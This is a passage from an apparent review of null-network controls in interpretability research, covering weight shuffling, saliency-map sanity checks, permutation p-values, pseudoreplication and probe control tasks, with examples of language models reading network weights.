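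The choice of checkpoint can matter a lot. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) trained a small network to sort satellite images into six kinds of land cover. Its accuracy on held-out images was 35.6% after the third weight update and 76.6% after the fourth. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights from the third update as text. At that point the network did slightly worse on the test images than always answering with the most common class. Claude offered a generic list of scenery, with 3% confidence in the classes, and got four of the six class names right. For the fully trained network, which was 99.57% accurate, it described photographs of animals and got none right. This is a single pair of runs, but it shows why a score of four out of six should be compared with a null, since someone who saw only that score might have concluded that Claude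 had read the weights.

### Changing the activations, the labels or the direction

The remaining constructions leave the weights unchanged. In a random rotation, the researcher multiplies every activation vector h by the same random orthogonal matrix Q. This preserves all distances and angles between activations, but the axes now point in arbitrary directions.

Rotating a layer's activations tests claims about single units. Suppose one unit in a layer of 768 is higher by 1 for faces than for other images, and the rest show no difference. A random rotation Q spreads this difference over all 768 coordinates, typically about 0.04 on each. If the original units are no more selective than the rotated coordinates, then the individual units are not special, even if the layer as a whole distinguishes faces well. Rotation is useless as a null for an ordinary linear probe. If the probe computes w·h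 from the activations h, then a probe with weights Qw gives exactly the same answers on the rotated activations Qh, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h.

Label permutation leaves the activations as they are and breaks only their link to the labels. Another version, which takes more compute, shuffles the labels before training the network itself. The network can memorize its training examples, so training still changes its weights, but it can't learn any general relation between inputs and labels.

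Testing whether a direction is special requires comparing it with other directions. The easiest choice is a random direction of the same length, but this baseline is often too weak because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose the variance is 100 along one direction in a 768-dimensional space and 1 along the other 767. The average variance along a random direction is then only (100 + 767)/768, or about 1.1. A proposed feature direction might therefore outperform random ones just because activations vary more along it. Drawing the random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, then equalizing their lengths, raises the average variance in this example roughly tenfold. Random units used as a baseline for ablation need similar matching, for instance on average activation.

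| Construction | What it keeps | What it destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | Architecture, inputs | All effects of training | Does the finding depend on training? |
| Redraw with matched mean and variance | Rough scale of each weight matrix | Outlying weights and their arrangement | Does it depend on more than the scale of the weights? |
| Weight shuffling | Exact set of weights in each layer | Which weight connects which units | Does it depend on how the weights are arranged? |
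| Embeddings kept, later layers randomized | Trained word vectors | What the later layers learned | Do the later layers add anything? |
| One block reinitialized | All other trained weights | What that block learned | Does it depend on this block? |
| Early checkpoint | Starting weights, early learning | Later learning | Does it develop along with the ability? |
| Random rotation of activations | Distances, angles, linear readability | Alignment with single units | Are the units special among all directions? |
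| Label permutation | Network, activations, label counts | Link between examples and labels | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
| Random units or directions, matched | Network; norm or covariance | The particular unit or direction | Does this one do more than similar ones? |

### Reordering units without changing the function

One kind of shuffle looks like a null but destroys nothing. The units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) have no natural order, so a researcher can renumber them freely, provided the next layer uses the new numbering too. Take a network with one hidden layer,

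f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list. Reordering the hidden units in both layers means replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. ReLU acts on each number separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it. The output is then W₂PᵀP ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Since PᵀP is the identity, this is the original function. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes this symmetry together with a second one. Multiplying everything that enters a ReLU unit by a positive number, and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number, also has no effect on the function.

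The table illustrates the difference from a null using a network with two hidden units that compares two numbers. The network's output is positive when the first number is larger and negative when the second is. The table shows the original network, two changes that preserve its function, and three that do not.

| Version | Hidden units | Output y | y for (5, 3) | y for (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
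| Original | h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | h₁ − h₂ | 2 | −2 |
| Units swapped in both layers | h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | −h₁ + h₂ | 2 | −2 |
| First unit doubled, then halved | h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 0.5h₁ − h₂ | 2 | −2 |
| Units swapped in the output layer only | h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | −h₁ + h₂ | −2 | 2 |
| First-layer weights shuffled | h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | h₁ − h₂ | 8 | 8 |
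| All weights redrawn (mean 0, variance 1) | h₁ = ReLU(0.3x₁ − 1.2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂) | 0.6h₁ − 0.9h₂ | −4.95 | −4.41 |

In the original network, the first unit is active only when the first number is larger. Swapping the units in both layers moves this behaviour to the second unit but leaves the mechanism intact. A researcher who used the swapped network as a null would find a unit exactly as selective as in the original, and might wrongly dismiss a real finding. The shuffled network has the same weight values as the original, but it adds the two numbers instead of comparing them.

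Consistent reordering tests for invariance. A sound method should reach the same conclusion before and after, whereas with a null one hopes the result will change. If reordering changes the conclusion, the conclusion depends on an arbitrary detail of how the weights are stored. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies this test to gradient-based decisions, such as which weights to remove from a network. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) applies it to programs that predict what an image shows from the weights of a network that encodes it. That paper reorders the hidden units and rescales them by factors between 1/16 and 16.

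A method can pass this test easily without explaining how the network works. In Kundu's study, Claude tried to name the Atari game that a network had learned to play. It was correct in 14 of 20 attempts, and in 6 of 8 after Kundu reordered the hidden units. Its correct answers relied on which inputs had unusually large weights and which actions the output layer favoured. Reordering the hidden units changes neither, and Kundu concluded that the control was close to trivial for Claude.

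### Language models that read weights

A language model that reads a network's weights and answers correctly might have carried out the network's calculation, or it might have recognized a statistical regularity in the weights that happens to go with certain behaviour. An invariance test cannot distinguish these explanations, because reordering the units preserves both the function and the regularity, and the model would give the same answer in either case.

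Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, separate them by reordering the columns of the output layer's weight matrix while leaving the preceding layer unchanged. The resulting network, the fourth version in the table above, gives the opposite answer to the original. Every layer still contains the same weights, with the same norms and singular values (a matrix's stretching factors). A reader that relies on statistics of single layers should therefore repeat its old answer, while one that calculates should give the new one. Statistics that combine two layers can change, so the control does not rule out every possible fingerprint.

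Most of the paper is about when this control is informative. Kumar and Najan require four things:

1. Some fingerprint must predict the right answers on the original networks. Otherwise fingerprints could not explain the reader's success in the first place.
2. The rewiring must work as intended, changing the outputs while preserving the statistics.
3. The change must be specific to the chosen rewiring. If any random rewiring has a similar effect, a correct prediction doesn't show that the reader followed this one.
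4. The researcher must know which model produced the answers.

They added the third condition after one of their own experiments failed it.

Their first experiment shows how a perfect score can be uninformative. They tested a leading commercial model, accessed through a subscription service, on 24 tiny networks with four inputs, eight hidden units and three classes. The model scored 100% on the original, reordered and rewired networks, and 29% when they withheld the weights. But predictors based on layer statistics scored only 29% and 26% on the original networks, below the 33% expected by chance. No known fingerprint could have explained the model's score on the original networks, so there was no such explanation for the rewiring to rule out. The service did not confirm which model had answered, and requests for two different models returned identical answers to every prompt.

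A collection of 60 image classifiers came closer to meeting the conditions. Statistics of the weights predicted each network's accuracy with 39% less error than a constant guess did. However, a network's accuracy after swapping two random columns predicted its accuracy after the chosen rewiring with a correlation of 0.975, so the effect was not specific. When Kumar and Najan switched to predicting the class of individual images, the effect became specific but the fingerprints stopped working. Their two predictors matched the network on about 22% of images, slightly fewer than they would have matched by always naming the network's most frequent class.

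Since no naturally trained networks met all the conditions, they built some that did. They planted a simple rule in the weights that gave the right class for 94.8% of inputs and that the rewiring did not affect. Among inputs whose class changed after rewiring, the planted rule gave the new class for 5.7%, and exact calculation gave it for all of them. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model they ran themselves, gave the new class for 90.6% and the old one for 1.0%. In a preregistered replication with 24 new networks, the figures were 87.5% and 0%. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen did no better with the weights than without them.

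The evidence that these readers followed the rewired function is good, but it comes from tiny networks with an artificial rule. The control detected fingerprint use only in the program that the researchers had written to use a fingerprint. The first condition is useful for much more than testing weight readers. A null network can rule out a rival explanation only if that explanation could account for the original finding and implies a different result for the null network.

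In one case from Ahmed's study, shuffling the weights did expose weak evidence. Ahmed trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes of vehicles and animals. Claude Opus 5.5 named the dataset from the weights with 90% confidence. Ahmed then shuffled the values within each of the network's 22 arrays, which cut its accuracy from 82% to 8%. Claude again answered CIFAR-10, now with 45% confidence, and stated that the weights supported "colour natural images", without detecting that they were scrambled.

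Claude cited differences between the colour channels in the first layer as evidence for natural images. Ahmed found a large difference in three of the 16 filters in the trained network and two in the shuffled one, so this evidence was nearly as common after shuffling. The shuffle removed a more meaningful pattern, a contrast between the outputs for vehicles and those for animals, and Claude correctly reported that it was missing. Ahmed ran this control only once and treats it as weaker evidence than another test, which renumbered the network's outputs. In that test, Claude still found the group of vehicle outputs but named them according to the usual CIFAR-10 order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. Claude had identified all ten of Kundu's untrained networks, so default starting weights are evidently easier to recognize than shuffled ones.

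### The saliency-map test of 2018

Weight randomization first became widely known through a test of saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a map that explains a network's decision must change when the network does. They tested this in three ways:

- In cascading randomization, they reinitialized the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. They compared the new map with the original at each step.
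- In independent randomization, they reinitialized one layer at a time and kept the others trained.
- In label randomization, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

The networks included Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

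The simplest method they tested, the gradient, measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. It passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. It failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's, also failed. For a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class.

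Two other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. A simpler variant multiplies the gradient at the real image by the image itself. Both kinds of map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized many layers. But the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, became random almost as soon as the top layers did. The maps therefore seemed to survive randomization when the researchers compared only absolute values, but comparing signed values showed that they had not.

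The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies by the image itself. For a linear model w·x and a blank starting image, it gives each pixel of x multiplied by its weight. If w is random, the result is a noisy copy of the picture. The gradient alone would be w, which is pure noise.

Convolution adds another source of structure. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. This pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so edges show up in the gradient map even if the filter is random.

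### What top-down randomization leaves in place

Critics accepted that explanations should depend on the network, but questioned whether the test measured this. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may too, because nothing else is there. The two maps can then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the network.

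Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right answer and the most visible object differ. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the test in 2018, passed on this task. Its maps covered the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random network. The paper shows example maps but no similarity scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. The examples are still enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that once the tasks are fair, the test may be too easy to show which method is better.

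*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) examined the randomization itself. Guided backpropagation did badly in the cascading test but clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients in a different test, which blurs the regions a map marks as important and measures how fast the network's score for the class falls. The blurring test has its own weakness, since it gives the network unnatural images, but the disagreement was large enough to need an explanation, and Binder and colleagues found two.

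One is that noise earns a good score. Many studies compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore pass. Gradients in deep networks are quite noisy, which helps them in this test for reasons unrelated to how well they explain anything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 review of such methods, accordingly calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

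The other explanation is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a random unit receives two groups of activations, equal in number, with every value in one group at least ten times every value in the other. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, when the strong group raises the unit's output, there is at most about a 3% chance that the weak group raises it by as much or more. A faithful map of the partly random network should therefore still highlight many of the same regions.

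Skip connections, which are standard in modern networks, preserve even more because they carry activations around a block and add them to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomized a late layer in ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The network could still partly perform its original task, so a good explanation should not have changed completely. The same problem affects any interpretability study that reinitializes a single transformer block, because transformers also have skip connections.

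Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but that researchers should not use it to rank methods by how much their maps change. They suggested leaving the skip path out of the comparison and randomizing from the bottom up, which removes the strong learned activations first.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revised tests in response to some of this criticism in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, so a method gains less from producing noisy maps. Gradient methods did worse under this version, and the largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. This small change suggests that the noise that averaging can remove explains only part of the original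 ranking.

The second test randomizes the whole network and does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It calculates the entropy of each map's values, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and reports the relative increase:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

A map that depends on the network should become more disordered when the network is randomized. None of the ten methods reached the entropy of a purely random map, and none was consistently best across the networks and datasets.

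Recent studies have adopted these repairs unevenly. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity after randomizing all layers and omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes only the last three layers of VGG16, an image network, and acknowledges that top-down tests have shortcomings. For one method, SplitLRP, the maps from before and after randomization had similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures. The method may be insensitive to the network, or its maps may faithfully reflect the many earlier layers that were still trained. Randomizing those layers too would help distinguish these explanations.

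## Turning null networks into a statistical test

Random networks differ from one another, so a single null network can't show whether a trained network's score is unusual. A researcher needs many of them and a rule for turning the comparison into a p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a procedure that works with any interpretability method:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits. For a probe, T could be accuracy on new examples. For a circuit, it could be how closely the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.
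2. Choose a kind of null network and generate B of them.
3. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and on every null network.
4. Count the null networks that score at least as high as the trained one, call this number b, and compute

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

If 2 of 99 null networks match or beat the trained network, p is 3/100.

### Why the formula adds 1

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. Suppose training made no difference to the score, so that the trained network's score behaves like one more draw from the null networks. Without ties, the trained network is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it ranks among the first k with probability k/(B + 1). A p-value of k/(B + 1) or less therefore occurs with exactly that probability. This holds for any B, and with 19, 99 or 999 null networks the false-positive rate at the 5% threshold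 is exactly 5%, as *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* points out for tests of this type.

The more obvious formula, b/B, estimates the share of all possible null networks that would match the trained one, but it produces too many false positives. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that when there is no effect, b/B is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 values 0, 1/B, 2/B, ..., 1. With 20 null networks, both 0 and 1/20 pass the 5% threshold, so the real false-positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%.

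P-values of zero do more harm when there are many tests, because they pass every multiple-testing correction. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 get a p-value of exactly zero. The same would happen with 30,000 SAE latents tested the same way.

### When trained and null networks are exchangeable

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis, swapping the trained network with a null network does not change the joint distribution of their scores. The conditions for exchangeability depend on how the researcher makes the null networks.

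Freshly initialized networks are the simplest case. They are independent draws from a known distribution, and the null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as theirs. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, call this a Monte Carlo test and distinguish it from a permutation test, which rearranges the original data to make the comparison data.

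Weight-shuffled networks belong to the second kind. They are not independent of the trained network because they all contain its weights. The test is still valid if, under the null hypothesis, shuffling doesn't change the distribution of the scores, and if the allowed shuffles form a mathematical group. This means the set must include the shuffle that moves nothing, the reverse of each shuffle, and the result of doing any two shuffles in a row. The set of all possible shuffles within a layer meets these three requirements.

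Restricting a permutation test to shuffles that look more thorough can invalidate it. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) gives the example of "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of the patients into the control group and half of the controls into the patient group. Several published studies used them because they seem to mix patients and controls well, but the set of balanced permutations is not a group in the mathematical sense, and tests that use it tend to produce far too many false positives.

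A label permutation test should not shuffle labels freely when examples are related. If 1,000 sentences come from 100 film reviews, sentences from the same review share a label and a style. Shuffling labels sentence by sentence breaks up these clusters and makes the null scores too low. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, handle such data with exchangeability blocks. In the film review example, a researcher would keep each review together and shuffle labels between whole reviews.

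### An example with 12 layers

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of a network's 12 layers and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive. The Bonferroni correction then requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or 1/240, for each layer. With B null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so the researcher needs at least 239 null networks before any layer can pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.0099, so no layer could pass however high its score.

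The maximum statistic, a method from brain imaging, needs far fewer null networks. The researcher records only the best layer's score from each null network, then compares every layer of the trained network with those maxima. With 19 null networks, a layer that scores higher than all 19 maxima has p = 1/20, already corrected for the search over layers.

Suppose the highest layer score in each of the 19 null networks falls between 0.71 and 0.76. In the trained network, layers 9 and 10 score 0.81 and 0.77. Both exceed all 19 maxima, so each has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. Layer 8 scores 0.75, which two maxima match or exceed, so its p-value is 3/20, or 0.15.

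Taking the maximum across layers works well only if the layers' scores are comparable. Suppose random networks score about 0.74 in layer 1 but only about 0.60 in layer 12, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A trained layer 12 that scores 0.72 is six standard deviations above its own null mean, but it fails the test because most of the maxima come from layer 1. Winkler and colleagues recommend statistics whose null distribution is the same for every test. One way to approximate this is to subtract each layer's mean and divide by its standard deviation before taking the maximum. The researcher should calculate both from all B + 1 networks, including the trained one, so that every network is treated the same way.

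Standardizing can also weaken a test. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the average activation of each SAE latent on two sets of prompts, and used the largest difference over all latents as its statistic. The researchers kept the raw difference because dividing by the standard deviation made the scores larger under shuffled labels than under the real ones. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles. No shuffle reached 31.55, so p is 1/201. The study's own ranking put a different latent first, with a difference of 11.87. A significant maximum shows only that at least one latent distinguishes the two sets of prompts, so researchers still need to compare each latent they want to discuss with the null maxima.

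### Repeating the search in every null run

The researcher must run the same search in every null network as in the trained network. Otherwise the comparison is circular in the same way as the voxel selection in brain imaging. Taking the maximum in every null network is one case of this requirement.

A simple case shows the size of the error. Suppose none of the 12 layers has a real effect and all scores, from trained and null networks alike, are independent draws from the same distribution. The researcher picks the best layer of the trained network and compares it with that same layer in 19 null networks. Each of the 31 scores (12 trained and 19 null) is equally likely to be the largest, so the chosen layer beats all 19 null scores with probability 12/31, or 39%, rather than the 5% implied by its p-value of 0.05. If the researcher picks the best of 768 units instead, the probability is 768/787,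 or 98%. The inflation is smaller in practice because real layers and units are correlated. If the researcher also picks the best layer or unit from each null network, the probability returns to 1/20.

Testing the chosen unit on new stimuli does not solve this problem. It removes the advantage from noise in the first set, but some units in a random network have real, repeatable preferences. A random filter that happens to respond to round shapes will respond to new faces just as it did to the old ones. The best of 768 random units may therefore look selective on any number of new images, and only searching null networks shows how selective it is likely to be.

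The requirement also applies to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher tunes, such as the strength of a probe's regularization. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) is a good example from medicine. The researchers shuffled the patients' outcomes 200 times, repeating all the tuning and cross-validation from the start each time. In interpretability, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a "selection-matched null". Each null run shuffles labels within matched pairs, then repeats the search with the same shortlist sizes, search budget and thresholds as the original.

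Informal choices are harder to repeat on null networks. If a researcher tried five prompt templates and kept the one that gave the clearest result, each null run should also try all five and keep the best. A researcher who can't reconstruct how the choices were made can instead fix them in advance and run the test on a network that wasn't used to make them.

### What counts as one observation

A study of one network can produce millions of numbers, but they vary for different reasons. More data on one source of variation supports conclusions only about that source.

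| What varies | How to sample more of it | What the extra data supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli | Use new inputs | The result holds for other inputs to this network |
| Units within one network | Record more of its units | A fuller description of this network |
| Null networks | Draw more random weights | A more exact p-value for this network |
| Trained networks | Repeat the training from new starting weights | The result holds for other networks trained this way |

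Pseudoreplication means counting related measurements as independent ones. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from a single simulation run, which amount to one experimental unit observed a million times. The paper recommends counting observations at the level where the experimental conditions vary independently, which for simulations is usually the random seed.

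Units in a neural network have the same problem because they receive the same inputs and come from the same initialization and training run. Suppose 6% of 4,000 units in a trained network prefer faces, compared with 4% of 4,000 units in one null network. A test that treats the units as independent gives a p-value of about 0.00004. But if the share ranges from 2% to 7% across 19 null networks, and 3 of them reach 6%, the network-level p-value is 4/20, or 0.2. Testing 4,000 units gives a precise estimate of the share in each network, but doesn't measure how much that share varies between random networks.

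Trained networks also vary with their starting weights. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten image classifiers that differed only in those weights, and all ten were between 84.4% and 85.9% accurate. For each network, they measured the distance between its activations for every pair of 1,000 images, then correlated these distances between networks. The networks agreed closely in the first layer but shared only 44% of the variance in the last. The average positions of the ten image categories were more consistent, sharing 88% of the variance. A claim about how a network arranges categories is therefore more likely to hold in a second network than a claim about individual images. Mehrer and colleagues recommend studying groups of networks, as experimenters study groups of participants.

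With several trained networks, researchers can also run a permutation test on the labels "trained" and "untrained." For three networks of each kind, there are 20 ways to choose which three to call trained, so if all three trained networks outscore all three untrained ones, the p-value is 1/20. With five of each, the p-value can be as low as 1/252. This test supports a conclusion about the training procedure, whereas comparing one trained network with any number of null networks supports a conclusion only about that network.

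In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to be helpful, harmless or both. They described the shape of the models' activations at each checkpoint from 64 overlapping samples of prompts. Because the overlapping samples weren't independent, they averaged the results across samples and shuffled whole training runs between the three objectives. With one run per objective, every relabelling gives the same total separation, so p is always 1. They therefore trained three runs per objective for three of the four models. Nine runs can be split into three groups of three in 280 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/280.

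Researchers can also estimate several kinds of variation together. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides a collection of BERT models trained from different seeds and a method called the Multi-Bootstrap. The method accounts for variation from pre-training seeds, fine-tuning seeds and limited test data, and makes inferences about the average over seeds. Repeating the training is too expensive for the largest language models, so most claims about them concern a single network.

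### Effect size and power

A p-value depends partly on how many null networks the researcher ran, and it can't fall below 1/(B + 1). The effect size against the null shows how far the trained network stands from the null networks:

Z = (trained score − mean null score) / standard deviation of the null scores.

Suppose a probe with two equally common labels is right on 73% of 1,000 test sentences, and probes on null networks average 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Guessing would average 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the trained network is more than 14 standard deviations above guessing. Its effect size Z against the null networks is only 3. The raw gain of 3 points is also worth reporting, because Z can be large even for a small gain if the null networks barely differ from one another. With only 19 null networks, the estimate of their standard deviation is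 uncertain by about 17%.

Nineteen null networks are enough for a valid test, but using more increases its power, the probability of detecting a real effect. If 1% of all possible null networks would match the trained one, there is a 17% chance that at least one of 19 does, and a single match prevents significance at 5%. With 99 null networks, up to four can match and the result is still significant, so the chance of missing the effect drops below 1%. Stable p-values near the threshold require more null networks. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a study of protein structures, calculates that it takes about 1,900 draws to reduce the standard error of a p-value near 0.05 to 0.005.

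Adding null networks improves the estimate of the null distribution but does not narrow it. The distribution does narrow with more stimuli, because each score is less noisy, although the real differences between random networks remain. Searching over more layers or units lowers power because the highest scores found in the null networks rise with the size of the search.

A non-significant result may mean only that the test was weak. Even a powerful test can't show that the trained model lacks the information, since random layers may preserve it too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore focuses on how much the trained model's result exceeds the null.

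To argue that the gain is negligible, a researcher has to say in advance how large a gain would matter, then show that the data rule out one that large. Suppose the average gain over several trained networks has a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 2 percentage points. This is good evidence against a gain of 5 points. An interval from −4 to 12 would also be non-significant, but it is compatible with both no gain and a large one.

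### A null hypothesis nobody believes

The main objection to these tests is that nobody believes a trained network is random, since it can translate text or recognize animals and a random network can't. We therefore seem to learn nothing by rejecting the hypothesis that the two are alike.

The null hypothesis concerns only the score, so knowing that a network was trained does not settle the test. Everyone knew that BERT was trained, but it was not obvious that its sentiment probes would fail to stand out from those on randomized copies. We learn less when a finding passes, because passing is evidence only that the score depends on training, and most researchers claim much more than that.

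More specific claims need null models that preserve more of the original's structure. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested whether several interpretability metrics correlate with better transfer scores across 21 multilingual models. One metric, ANC, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with transfer, and shuffling the scores among all the models gave p = 0.0001. But the models came from several families, and differences between families could have produced the correlation. Shuffling scores only within families, which preserves those differences, raised the p-value to 0.405. Another metric, ILO, had a correlation of 0.90 and passed both tests, with p = 0.014 in the stricter within-family test.

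The free shuffle showed that ANC and transfer were related. The stricter shuffle tested whether the relation also held among models of the same family, and the study found no good evidence that it did. The stricter test has limited power because each family has so few models, so a weaker relation within families remains possible.

Malhotra and colleagues used a similarly specific null for their claim that activations change most in the first third of fine-tuning. They kept every checkpoint and shuffled only the order. An untrained network could not have tested this claim, because it concerns when the changes happened. The early concentration was significant in 11 of 12 combinations of model and objective. But any training run that starts fast and then slows down could pass this test, so it does not show that the early changes are specific to learning helpfulness or harmlessness. Testing for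 specificity would require a null that keeps the fast start, such as fine-tuning for the same number of steps on unrelated text.

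## Probes compared with untrained networks and shuffled labels

Probes are among the easiest interpretability findings to test against null networks, because a probe's score can be used directly as the test statistic. Researchers have made such comparisons since at least 2018, and the results range from ties to gaps of more than 20 percentage points.

### What a probe's accuracy combines

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through a network and records one layer's activation vector h for each input. The probe computes a score for each class,

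s = Wh + b,

and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's own weights W and b, and the network stays as it was. For a continuous property such as latitude, researchers usually use ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the activations and penalizes large weights. They report R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

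The researcher scores the probe on inputs left out of its training, often by tenfold cross-validation. This means dividing the data into ten parts and testing a probe on each part after training it on the other nine.

Suppose a probe labels words with their part of speech and is right 97% of the time. The network may have used the surrounding words to work out that "love" is a verb in "they love it". But many words can be labelled correctly without context, and the activations identify the word, so the probe may have memorized each word's tag from thousands of labelled examples. Randomizing the network removes what the network learned, but the activations still identify the word and the probe can still memorize its tag. A researcher can measure how much the probe can memorize by training it on arbitrary labels.

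### Random encoders and control tasks

Two studies from 2018 found that probes can do well on random networks. Conneau and colleagues found that probes recover information with high accuracy from randomized sentence representations, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Zhang and Bowman compared trained and untrained versions of a recurrent network that adds context to word embeddings. Probes predicted parts of speech almost as accurately from the untrained versions, according to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The trained versions did clearly better when the probe had fewer training examples, presumably because a probe with little data can't memorize a tag for every word.

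Hewitt and Liang measured memorization directly with a control task. They drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it wherever the word appeared. If "love" drew "preposition", then every "love" in the data became a preposition. A language model has no reason to learn such pairings, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from the activations and memorizing its tag. Ordinary label permutation would not test this, because a separate random label for each occurrence gives the probe nothing it can carry over to new sentences. They defined a probe's selectivity as

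selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their part-of-speech results for ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers. In the last row, an untrained recurrent network replaces those layers but still receives ELMo's trained word embeddings.

| Activations | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
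| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained recurrent network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe improved its accuracy by 0.1 points on real labels and by 21.6 points on random control labels. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% with real labels and 93.0% with random ones. Dropout, the most popular way to limit the complexity of such probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

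ELMo's second layer may have learned more about parts of speech than accuracy alone suggests. The untrained network came within 0.3 points of it, but words were harder to identify from the second layer, as its lower control accuracy shows. Hewitt and Liang inferred that the probe must have relied on something else there, such as grammatical information from the context, which is plausible, though the evidence is indirect.

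Selectivity also needs an untrained-network baseline. The untrained network has a selectivity of 20.6, which is quite high, yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property.

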